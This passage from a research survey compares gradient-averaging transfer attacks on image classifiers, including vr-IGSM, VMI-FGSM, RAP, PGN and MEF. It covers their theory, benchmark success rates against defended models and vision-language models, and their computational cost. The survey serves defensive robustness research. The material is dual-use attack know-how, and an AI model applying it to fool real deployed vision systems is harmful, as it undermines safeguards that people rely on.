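| CaiT-S/24 | Convolutional | 36.6 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 60.5 |
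| Visformer-S | Transformers | 42.5 | 55.2 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
| Visformer-S | Convolutional | 32.1 | 42.2 | 48.7 | 61.7 |

VMI-FGSM improved on MI-FGSM for every source model, so variance tuning also works on transformers. ATT did better than VMI-FGSM with about one gradient evaluation per step, compared with 21 for VMI-FGSM. Because ATT changes several things at once, these results do not separate the contribution of lower variance to its lead from that of weakening attention.

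### Four meanings of "variance"

vr-IGSM, VMI-FGSM, SVRE and ATT are all meant to reduce gradient variance, but their papers use "variance" in different senses. Zhu and colleagues describe GRA in terms of relevance instead, although it uses the same kind of difference between a point and its neighbours as VMI-FGSM. Of the five methods in the table, only ATT computes a statistical variance. The amounts of computation in the table are for the usual settings, with four source models for SVRE.

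| Method | What varies | What the attack does | Gradient evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| vr-IGSM | One model's gradient over random noise on the current image | Averages over noisy copies | 20 |
| VMI-FGSM | The gradient between the previous image and its neighbours | Adds the difference to the current gradient | 21 |
| GRA | The gradient between the current image and its neighbours | Keeps a fraction of the difference, set by cosine similarity | 21 |
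| SVRE | The gradient across the models of an ensemble | Corrects one randomly chosen model at a time towards the ensemble | 36 |
| ATT | The token gradients within each layer and their spread across layers | Shrinks the largest token gradients | 1 |

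## Why averaged gradients transfer better: explanations and tests, 2019–2026

Averaging gradients improves transfer even though the attacker computes the average on the source model alone, so an explanation must connect the source model to the target. Researchers have looked at the angle between the two models' gradients, how quickly those gradients change, and the shape of the source model's loss around the finished adversarial example.

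### Gradient alignment and loss variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, replaced the target's loss with its linear approximation. Let ĝ be the source model's gradient at the original image and g the target's. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best linearised attack on the source adds εĝ/‖ĝ‖₂, which raises the target's loss by about

ε · S · R, where S = ‖g‖₂ and R = ĝᵀg / (‖ĝ‖₂‖g‖₂)

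S is the size of the target's gradient, which the attacker cannot change. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and equals 1 in a white-box attack, so it gives the share of the white-box increase in loss that remains after transfer. With a cosine of 0.1, a tenth of the increase remains, which may be enough if S is large, because a tiny white-box change would then fool the target.

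For sign attacks such as vr-IGSM, the share of the white-box increase that transfers is instead sign(ĝ)ᵀg/‖g‖₁, where ĝ is the source gradient and g is the target gradient. If ĝ = (1, 2, 1) and g = (3, −1, 1), the cosine is only 0.25, but the sign step achieves 60% of the white-box increase. The cosine is therefore only a rough guide to how well a sign attack transfers.

A third quantity, V, is the variance of the source model's loss at a given input when the model is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data. If V is large, a loss peak that an attack finds on one trained network may not exist on another.

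Demontis and colleagues tested these measures on MNIST images of 8s and 9s, training the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 digits. They trained five kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Regularisation penalises complexity and usually gives a smoother function. For all five kinds, the strongly regularised version was the better source, and the reported significance levels imply that this held in all ten repetitions. On a set of Android apps, where the attack disguised malware, it held in at least nine of ten.

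Higher R correlated with greater similarity between the perturbations that the attack found on the source and on the target, and with a higher transfer error rate relative to the white-box error rate. Both correlations were statistically significant. Sources with lower V also transferred better on average.

These models were much simpler than ImageNet networks, for which a linear approximation is less reliable. Demontis and colleagues also caution that S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm.

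Wu and Zhu measured R directly with a cosine test and found that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input raised it. The link to V is less direct because V describes differences between training runs, while vr-IGSM averages over nearby inputs to a single network. Averaging would reduce both kinds of variation if each training run produced its own small fluctuations in the loss, but Demontis and colleagues did not test averaged gradients.

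### Bounds for smooth models

R compares gradients at one point, and the comparison becomes less reliable as the attack moves away from it. *TRS* (2021) measures this with a constant β. A model is β-smooth if, for any two inputs and any label,

‖∇J(x₁, y) − ∇J(x₂, y)‖₂ ≤ β‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

A smaller β means a smoother loss, and a linear loss has β = 0. The rippled loss used earlier, J(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), has β = 40. Averaging it over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 reduces β to about 5.4.

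The paper proves a lower and an upper bound on the probability of transfer between a source model F and a target model G. Transfer here means that both models classify the original correctly and both misclassify the adversarial example. The bounds assume that both models are β-smooth, that the budget ε is in the ℓ2 norm, and that the attack fools F with probability at least 1 − α. For untargeted attacks, the lower bound is

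P ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2s_min)

Here η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on unmodified inputs, and s_min is the smallest cosine between their gradients over all inputs and labels. The constants c_F and c_G compare the lowest loss of any wrong label after the attack with the true label's loss before it. Both are scaled by the size of the gradient and include a correction for β.

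The upper bound also assumes that no gradient is longer than B and that ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive:

P ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + s_max)/2)) − βε²]

ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unmodified inputs, s_max is the largest cosine, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives a wrong label on an unmodified input.

More similar gradients raise both bounds on transfer. A smaller β, meaning smoother models, raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one, so smoothness makes gradient similarity a better predictor of transfer but does not by itself cause it. Two smooth models with perpendicular gradients should share few adversarial examples.

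The bounds give little numerical information about real networks. Unless c_G is negative, which is unlikely, the lower bound is above zero only if s_min exceeds 0.5, but the cosines that Wu and Zhu measured were below about 0.2. The theorems also require both models to be smooth, while averaging smooths only the source's loss.

*TRS* used the theory to train ensembles whose members share fewer weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to make its members' gradients less similar had 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ε = 0.01 (pixels 0–1). Adding a penalty on gradient size at each training image raised accuracy to 15.7%, and penalising the largest gradient found near each image raised it to 50.5%. Low gradient similarity at the training images was therefore not enough, but the penalties probably also made each member harder to attack on its own, so these results do not isolate the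 effect on transfer.

### Flat maxima: RAP and PGN

According to the flatness hypothesis, an adversarial example in a wide region of high loss should transfer better to a new model than one on a narrow peak. A small change to the model may shift a narrow peak away from the example, but a wide region would probably still cover it. The hypothesis is based on an analogy with training, in which networks whose weights lie in a wide region of low training loss often do better on new data than networks whose weights lie in a narrow one. The new model corresponds to the new data.

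Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, look for such a region by raising the lowest loss near the example:

maximise over x′ in the norm ball: min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ ε_n of J(x′ + n, y)

RAP starts from the current example and takes several steps that lower the loss, to find the nearby point that is worst for the attack. It then updates the current example using the gradient at that point. A late-start version runs the ordinary attack for the first 100 of 400 iterations.

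vr-IGSM maximises the average loss in the neighbourhood, which can prefer a different example. Suppose the losses at five points around one example are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, while another example has a loss of 4.5 at all five. The first has the higher average, 5, but RAP would choose the second because its minimum is higher.

The table shows untargeted success rates for RAP without the late start, with ε = 16 on a pixel scale of 0–255.

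| Source and target | I-FGSM (%) | I-FGSM with RAP (%) | MI-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM with RAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 79.2 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 95.0 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 34.6 | 57.0 | 50.3 | 75.9 |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 85.8 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 76.2 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 60.5 | 73.0 |

On average, RAP added 9.6 points to I-FGSM and 16.3 to MI-FGSM, but it needed seven to nine times as many gradient evaluations. With VGG-16 as the source, it added more than 12 points to MI-FGSM but hardly changed I-FGSM's results. The flatness hypothesis does not obviously explain this difference.

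RAP also improved targeted attacks. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, MI-FGSM's targeted success rate rose from 6.3% to 17.5% with RAP and to 29.6% with late-start RAP. Qin and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service, with 500 images. Adding late-start RAP to an attack that already combined momentum with several image transformations raised successes from 232 to 342. They counted an attack as successful if the target label, or one with a similar meaning, was among the ten labels the service returned.

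Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, measure flatness by the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. Their objective for penalizing gradient norm (PGN) is

maximise over x′ in the norm ball: J(x′, y) − λ · max over z near x′ of ‖∇J(z, y)‖₂

They first tested a simplified version that penalised the gradient at one random neighbour. With Inception v3 as the source model, the penalty raised average success across seven target models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM.

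Following the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so PGN estimates them from two ordinary gradients. At a random neighbour x̃ it computes g′, moves a short distance against g′, and computes g* at the new point. The two gradients combine into

(1 − δ) · g′ + δ · g*

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. PGN averages this over 20 neighbours per step and adds momentum, so ten steps take 400 gradient evaluations. The neighbours can differ from the current image by up to 48 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

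At the usual setting of δ = 0.5, the formula averages g′ and g*. PGN therefore follows the mean gradient of 40 points near the image, much as vr-IGSM does with a different choice of points. PGN's success could come from a flatter maximum, better alignment with the target's gradient, or both.

The published algorithm also divides the short move by the ℓ1 norm of g′. Implemented as written, the move would change pixel values by an average of about six millionths of a unit on the 0–255 scale, so g* would be almost the same as g′ and the penalty would have hardly any effect. Dividing by the average absolute derivative instead would give an average change of 1.6 units.

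*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) concludes from the success of RAP and PGN that flatness and transfer are positively correlated. The success rates are not enough to support this conclusion. Ge and colleagues hypothesize that, of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one in the flatter region tends to transfer better. Comparing the average success of two attacks does not test this hypothesis, because the attacks differ in more than flatness.

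### Smoothing the loss or training a smooth source

An attacker can smooth a source model's loss by averaging over nearby inputs, or use a source model made smooth by training. Averaging leaves the model unchanged and lets the attacker choose the noise level, but every step needs many gradient evaluations. A model made smooth by training needs only one evaluation per step, but the training also changes what the model has learned, so any better transfer may have a cause other than smoothness.

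*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tunes a source model to match the output probabilities of another network. The aligned model had smaller gradients at unmodified images, noisy images and especially PGD examples. PGD examples made on the aligned model transferred better and lay in flatter regions, although PGD does not search for such regions. This fits the flatness explanation, but it also fits the alignment explanation, because the fine-tuning makes one model's predictions resemble another's.

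The regularised sources that Demontis and colleagues tested are a simpler case, because the stronger and weaker versions used the same learning algorithm and had similar accuracy.

Adversarial training can also produce a smoother source model. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, PGD examples transferred to a PGD-trained model far better from an adversarially trained source than from an ordinary one. But the adversarially trained source and the target had the same kind of training, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to ordinary models.

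### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, accept the flatness hypothesis but argue that RAP and PGN can settle in the wrong places. They describe two measures of flatness within a radius ξ of the example. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in loss:

Ψ₀ = max over z near x′ of [J(x′) − J(z)]

First-order flatness, which PGN tries to reduce, uses the gradient:

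Ψ₁ = ξ · max over z near x′ of ‖∇J(z)‖₂

For both measures, a lower value means a flatter region. Zhang and colleagues argue that RAP can get stuck if its search radius is too small, and that PGN can misclassify a small flat area surrounded by steep slopes as truly flat. They call the second problem deceptive flatness and minimise a weighted sum of the two measures to avoid it.

If ξ is an ℓ2 radius, though, Ψ₀ cannot exceed Ψ₁, because the loss cannot fall by more than the distance times the steepest slope, so a small Ψ₁ rules out a steep drop within that radius. PGN can still miss steep slopes because it samples only a few points, and steep slopes may lie beyond the radius, so the criticism applies to the search rather than to the measure.

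Their attack, AFA, did not work well with the flatness objective alone. The combined gradient sometimes changed sign after about seven steps, and success rates were much lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the gradients from three neighbouring points directly, so each sample contributes

g₀ + λ · [½(g₁ − g₀) + ½(g₃ − g₂)] + g₁ + g₂ + g₃

With their settings, λ is about 0.003, so this is almost exactly the sum of four gradients, which makes AFA in effect another averaging attack.

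The table gives their success rates with Inception v3 as the source model and ε = 16/255, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The gradient evaluation counts are calculated from the stated settings.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Inception v4 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | Adversarially trained Inception v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP, late start | about 3,400 | 80.6 | 23.7 | 17.0 |
| PGN | 400 | 90.5 | 50.7 | 64.4 |
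| AFA | 800 | 95.2 | 56.7 | 73.0 |

RAP optimizes for flatness most directly and used by far the most computation, yet it transferred worst. The two attacks that average gradients over a wide neighbourhood did much better, especially against the adversarially trained model. This suggests that averaging matters more than the flatness penalty, though the attacks also differ in neighbourhood size and number of steps. Plots for individual images show flatter loss surfaces around AFA's examples, but averaging over a neighbourhood would tend to produce flatter surfaces anyway.

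Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound that shows what flatness leaves out. In terms of the loss J, it is

average target loss near x′ ≥ source loss at x′ − Ψ − D

where Ψ is their combined flatness measure and D is the largest difference between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. The attacker can reduce Ψ on the source model, but cannot measure D without access to the target. If D is large, even a perfectly flat maximum may not transfer.

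### Which explanation fits the exceptions

Gradient alignment best explains the known exceptions. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wu and colleagues, averaging barely helped attacks from or against LeNet, which would be expected if LeNet's gradients stayed poorly aligned with the other networks'. Flatness alone would predict an improvement, since averaging can find a wide maximum on a poor model too, so the flatness explanation needs a large D to account for the lack of one.

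LeNet is also an exception to the advice to use a simple source model. This is consistent with the results of Demontis and colleagues, who compared simpler and more complex versions of the same classifier at similar accuracy. LeNet has a different architecture and is much less accurate than the other networks.

The lower bound on transfer in *TRS* subtracts both models' error rates, which total 30.7% for LeNet and ResNet-20 but 13.4% for ResNet-20 and DenseNet. The higher total appears to predict LeNet's poor transfer in both directions, but the error rates are in the formula partly because it counts only images that both models originally classify correctly. They also affect how much transfer the bound guarantees, not how much averaging should add.

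Alignment also explains why averaging usually weakened white-box attacks in the tests by Shi and colleagues, since R is already 1 there.

It is harder to explain why transfer between two models differs by direction, as in the large gap between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13, because R at the original image is the same both ways. The size of the target's gradient can differ, and so can how well the source's gradient keeps its direction during the attack. Averaging also makes alignment depend on which model is the source, because the attacker smooths only the source. Testing these possibilities would require measuring R at every step of the attack, with each model as the source in turn.

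## Which attack is stronger in which setting: comparisons up to 2026

When the attacker has the target's own gradients, PGD is about as strong as attacks that average gradients and needs much less computation. When adversarial examples are made on one model and used against another, the averaging attacks are clearly stronger. This ranking comes from separate experiments, because no published study seems to have tested vr-IGSM directly against PGD or VMI-FGSM.

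### The studies that compare several attacks

The most recent comparison includes I-FGSM, PGD and VMI-FGSM but gives little evidence of how they rank. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on four medical image datasets, with five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They report only each attack's average success over the budgets. In transfer, the six attacks that used one source model all scored between 80.5% and 81.4%. Taken at face value, this would mean neither momentum nor variance tuning helps.

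The models are a more likely explanation. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and did not fine-tune them on the medical images, so the networks probably mislabelled most images without any attack. They do not report accuracy on unmodified images, which would test this. When the budget increased sixteenfold, transfer success between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. They conclude that success is largely unrelated to the size of the change, but the same pattern would appear if most of the "successes" were ordinary mistakes.

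The seventh attack, an ensemble, reached 92.3% in transfer. However, it combined the gradients of all models in a family and was tested on that same family, so the target was apparently one of its sources.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is more informative, though it includes neither PGD nor vr-IGSM. They ran each attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16/255 on a 0–1 pixel scale, usually with ResNet-50 as the source model. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps and targeted attacks for 300. They tested the resulting images on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defended models.

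*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* includes PGD in its comparison. Its main tests used ResNet-34 as the source model and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the models classified correctly, with ε = 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1 and a step size of ε/10. The table shows success rates for some of the attacks. Neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS) averages gradients around the current image and searches for a flat region of high loss.

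| Attack | ResNet-34, white-box (%) | Inception v3 (%) | Swin-T transformer (%) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7 | 20.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 20.6 | 13.5 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.6 | 20.8 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| AutoAttack | 99.6 | 20.7 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 15.1 | 30.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.4 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
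| PGN | 100.0 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 32.5 | 56.4 |
| NCS | 100.0 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 34.9 | 60.7 |

The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an Inception network extracts from the adversarial images and from the originals. A higher value means the two sets differ more.

### White-box attacks on ordinary models

Iterated attacks almost always fool an ordinary classifier. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every iterated gradient-based attack fooled ResNet-50 at least 95% of the time, about twice as often as FGSM. When success rates are this close to 100%, a difference of a percentage point or two is weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another.

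PGD's slightly lower score of 98.7% in the ResNet-34 tests is probably due to its short steps. After a random start, ten steps of ε/10 leave many pixels short of the edge of the ε-ball, so longer steps would probably have removed the difference.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, leave more room to compare attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* tested two of them on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. In half the tests, the prompt also included text that a separate program had read from the image. The table gives the share of correct answers, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

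| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, question only (%) | LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text (%) | PrismVLM, question only (%) | PrismVLM, with extracted text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 61.9 |
| FGSM | 37.2 | 53.7 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| PGD | 22.1 | 37.5 | 26.1 | 31.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 20.9 | 37.2 | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| NCS | 22.1 | 36.3 | 25.8 | 31.1 |
| AdaMI | 18.5 | 33.4 | 21.5 | 24.5 |

PGD, MI-FGSM and NCS came within 1.2 points of one another in all four white-box tests. NCS transferred far better than the other two, but it took almost 14 times as long as PGD in a timing test on ResNet-34. This extra computation barely improved its white-box results, as the alignment explanation would predict.

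AdaMI, the attack that the same work proposes, did better by changing the step. It keeps MI-FGSM's running sum g but replaces the sign with

g / √v, where v ← β · v + (1 − β) · g²

Each pixel value has its own g and v. With β = 0, the ratio g/√v is the sign of g, and the attack takes the same direction as MI-FGSM. With β = 0.5, an old v of 4 and a new g of 1, v becomes 2.5 and the ratio is about 0.63. A pixel therefore takes a shorter step when its running sum g has shrunk. The overall step length also falls over time, so AdaMI, like Auto-PGD, does not move every pixel by a fixed amount at every step. AdaMI's inventors measured its lead of 2 to 7 points over the best of the other attacks in their own tests.

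Attacks called "PGD" can differ in strength. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) also attacked a version of LLaVA-1.5, along with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a set of general questions about photographs, and ran the attack for 5 to 30 steps depending on the budget (on a 0–1 pixel scale).

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B, correct (%) | Llama 3.2 Vision, correct (%) |
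|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

At 8/255, PGD lowered LLaVA's score by only 8.4 points here, while in the TextVQA tests it removed more than half of the correct answers to the plain questions. The questions differ, and so does the scoring: Fox and colleagues leniently also accept an answer that contains a human answer or forms part of one. But the attack itself may have been weak. At a budget of 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still answered about half of the questions correctly. Some questions can be guessed without the picture, but Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign. Another warning sign is that a budget of 128/255 did less damage to Llama than one of 8/255.

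Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was more robust than LLaVA because it lost fewer points of accuracy, particularly at large budgets. But Llama also started with far lower accuracy, and at 8/255 it lost 23% of its correct answers, compared with 10% for LLaVA. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also well below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap they attribute mainly to their setup, such as the prompt format. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model resists PGD better.

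### White-box attacks on adversarially trained models

The details of a white-box attack matter most against adversarially trained models, because a simple attack fails on many images. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, restarts, adaptive steps and other losses lowered robust accuracy by about three percentage points compared with a single PGD run. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack was often much larger on defences with masked gradients.

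The recent benchmarks use adversarially trained classifiers only as transfer targets, so they do not show how well vr-IGSM or VMI-FGSM would work with full access to these classifiers. There is little reason to expect an advantage, since averaging usually weakened white-box attacks in Shi and colleagues' tests, although those tests used little noise. Adversarial training also tends to smooth the loss, which leaves less gradient variation for averaging to remove.

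Ten steps of vr-IGSM with 20 noisy copies take 200 gradient evaluations, which would be better used for ten 20-step PGD runs from different starting points. Defences that make random choices are an exception, because the attacker has to average over the defence's randomness.

### Transfer to ordinary models

The attacks rank differently when the target is a different network. This table gives their average success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, excluding the source model.

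| Attack | Three convolutional networks (%) | Four vision transformers (%) | Five defended models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| RAP | 78.9 | 43.1 | 37.6 |
| GRA | 83.3 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| PGN | 86.8 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 |

I-FGSM transferred worst, behind even one-step FGSM. Momentum added 20 points against convolutional networks without extra computation. Variance tuning, which does require extra computation, then added 15 points against those networks and 24 against transformers, so it helped more when the target differed more from the source.

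MEF, from the 2024 work on maximin expected flatness, was the best gradient-based attack. It uses neighbourhood conditional sampling and appears to be a later version of NCS, the best of the existing attacks in the ResNet-34 tests. Much the same method therefore ranks highly in both benchmarks, although they use different source models and budgets.

Zhu and colleagues had apparently copied their figures for VMI-FGSM from an earlier paper, which left GRA's advantage over it in doubt. Wang and colleagues resolved this doubt by running both attacks themselves. They found GRA ahead by 16 to 18 points in all three groups, though its wider neighbourhood may account for part of this lead.

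Wang and colleagues point out that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, scored below it, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. The ranking can also depend on the target model. RAP scored 14 points higher than VMI-FGSM against convolutional networks but almost 4 points lower against transformers.

PGD transfers about as badly as I-FGSM. In the ResNet-34 tests, the two were tied against Inception v3, and I-FGSM was 4 points ahead against DenseNet-121. AutoAttack is the standard test of robustness, but neither it nor Auto-PGD transferred any better. AutoAttack only has to make the source model misclassify the example. An attack that stops as soon as this happens may leave the example just past the source model's decision boundary, where another model may still classify it correctly.

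In the same comparison, attacks with equal budgets changed images by different amounts. MI-FGSM's FID was more than twice PGD's, and NCS's was more than four times PGD's. Attacks that transfer well seem to use more of the change that ε permits. But FID is computed from an Inception network's features, so an attack that disturbs many networks would raise it even if people noticed no difference.

Transfer rates can be much lower outside ImageNet. On Chinese traffic sign classifiers, adversarial examples made on ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-101 only 2.0% of the time with I-FGSM, 8.2% with MI-FGSM and 12.8% with NCS. The attacks ranked in the same order as before.

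#### Several source models and transformer sources

The two benchmarks do not confirm the benefit that Xiong and colleagues reported for SVRE, the variance-reduced ensemble attack. When Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on four convolutional networks at once, SVRE succeeded 54.2% of the time against the transformers and 49.2% against the defended models, while plain averaging of the source models reached 54.4% and 50.4%. Of SVRE and three similar methods, only one outperforms plain averaging in their table, by 0.3 points on average, although Wang and colleagues write that all four do.

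In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, attacks using three source models fooled ResNet-101 25.1% of the time with SVRE, 32.2% with MI-FGSM and 41.3% with VMI-FGSM. SVRE may have run without momentum in that test, which would explain part of its lower rate. Still, the large gain originally reported for SVRE may depend on the implementation or the choice of models.

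ATT, which shrinks large token gradients, held up better. With a vision transformer as the source, it fooled the three other transformers 75.0% of the time on average, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor TGR. Against the convolutional networks, its lead over TGR was only about one percentage point, whereas Ming and colleagues had reported a lead of seven for a similar source.

### Transfer to defended models

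An average over defences hides large differences between them. One of the five in the benchmark is an adversarially trained classifier. The other four work as follows:

- **HGD** runs the image through a network that removes perturbations.
- **Randomised smoothing** adds noise to several copies of the image and takes a vote.
- **NRP** uses a network trained to purify images.
- **DiffPure** adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

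| Attack | Adversarial training (%) | HGD (%) | Randomised smoothing (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
| GRA | 49.7 | 73.6 | 43.1 | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| PGN | 49.0 | 75.2 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |

HGD stopped I-FGSM almost completely but failed against MEF. Success rates against the adversarially trained model varied much less. The weakest attack tested scored 38.4%, and the strongest scored only ten points higher. Most of these successes are probably images that the model misclassifies even without an attack, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images and this benchmark counts every wrong label as a success.

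The ResNet-34 tests show the same contrast at half the budget. Success against HGD rose from 5.2% with I-FGSM to 48.1% with NCS, but success against an adversarially trained model rose only from 32.1% to 35.8%. Transfer attacks have thus become much better at getting past image-cleaning defences but have made little progress against adversarial training.

GRA and PGN sometimes slightly outperformed MEF against defended targets. Other changes to the attack had a larger effect. TIM, which blurs the gradient, raised MI-FGSM's success rate against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, but lowered it against the Swin transformer from 28.1% to 19.0%. DRA, which fine-tunes the source model, reached a success rate of 70.8% against the adversarially trained model and 85.7% against randomised smoothing. OPS, which combines random perturbations with many image transformations, reached 88.9% against DiffPure.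 Wang and colleagues caution against ranking attacks from different categories against each other, since an attacker can combine them.

In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (June 2026) defend against transfer attacks with a network that removes perturbations. They trained it on adversarial examples from several models in turn, because earlier cleaning networks worked poorly when the attacker's source model differed from the protected model. They report average defence rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, with ResNet-34 as the protected model. These figures are for attackers without access to the protected model, and white-box attacks broke several earlier cleaning defences that had looked strong.

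### Targeted transfer

Making an unseen model output one chosen label is harder than making it output any wrong label. Running an attack for many steps usually harms untargeted transfer, but Wu and colleagues found that it can help targeted transfer. The logit attack, which Zhao, Liu and Larson introduced in 2021, builds on this by running the simple iterative loop for 300 steps with a different loss.

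The usual targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target label. The gradient of this loss vanishes when the source model becomes almost certain of that label, just as it does for PGD when a model is almost certain of the true label. The logit attack avoids this by maximising the target label's logit.

The direction of the step may matter as well. Cross-entropy raises the target label's score relative to an average of the other labels' scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the target label has a probability of 0.99 and one rival has 0.009, that rival gets 90% of the weight. The attack then mainly widens the gap between the target and the source model's second choice, but another model may have a different second choice.

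The table gives average targeted success rates from the benchmark, with 300 steps and ResNet-50 as the source.

| Attack | Source model (%) | Three convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | Five defended models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip (another loss) | 100.0 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Logit attack | 57.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| CFM (mixes in features of other images) | 99.1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 11.1 |
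| Everywhere (attacks many regions) | 99.8 | 60.5 | 49.1 | 11.8 |
| L2T (learned transformations) | 100.0 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 18.5 |
| OPS (random perturbations and transformations) | 84.4 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 47.9 |

The logit attack transferred better than Po+Trip, a more elaborate loss, but much worse than methods that vary the image or its features. This benchmark result may understate how well the logit attack transfers, because its success rate on the source model was 57.2%, which is surprisingly low for a white-box attack with 300 steps. Most of the other attacks came close to 100%.

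Wang and colleagues call the Everywhere attack the best in its category, but L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, equalled or beat it on every model in their table. Their targeted tables don't include I-FGSM with cross-entropy, PGD, vr-IGSM or VMI-FGSM. The best evidence that averaging over noise helps targeted transfer still comes from the 2018 experiments, but the averaging attack in those experiments also used far more gradient evaluations.

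### Cost in gradient evaluations

The benchmarks fix the number of steps, which favours attacks that compute many gradients per step. The table shows how much computation it takes to produce one adversarial example at typical settings.

| Attack | Setting | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 step | 1 |
| I-FGSM, MI-FGSM or one PGD run | 10 steps | 10 |
| vr-IGSM | 5 steps, 20 noisy copies | 100 |
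| vr-IGSM | 10 steps, 20 noisy copies | 200 |
| VMI-FGSM, GRA | 10 steps, 20 neighbours | 210 |
| Logit attack | 300 steps | 300 |
| SVRE | 10 steps, four source models | 360 |
| PGN | 10 steps, 20 neighbours | 400 |
| AutoAttack | image that resists every attack | over 1,000, plus 5,000 queries |
| PGD with restarts | 20 runs of 100 steps | 2,000 |

Only a few comparisons give each attack the same number of gradient evaluations. Wu and colleagues gave I-FGSM and vr-IGSM 100 each in their main ImageNet test, and Xiong and colleagues gave the plain ensemble attack as many as SVRE. VMI-FGSM and GRA happen to use the same number. Neither of the two ImageNet benchmarks generally equalises computation, although Wang and colleagues recommend that future work report it.

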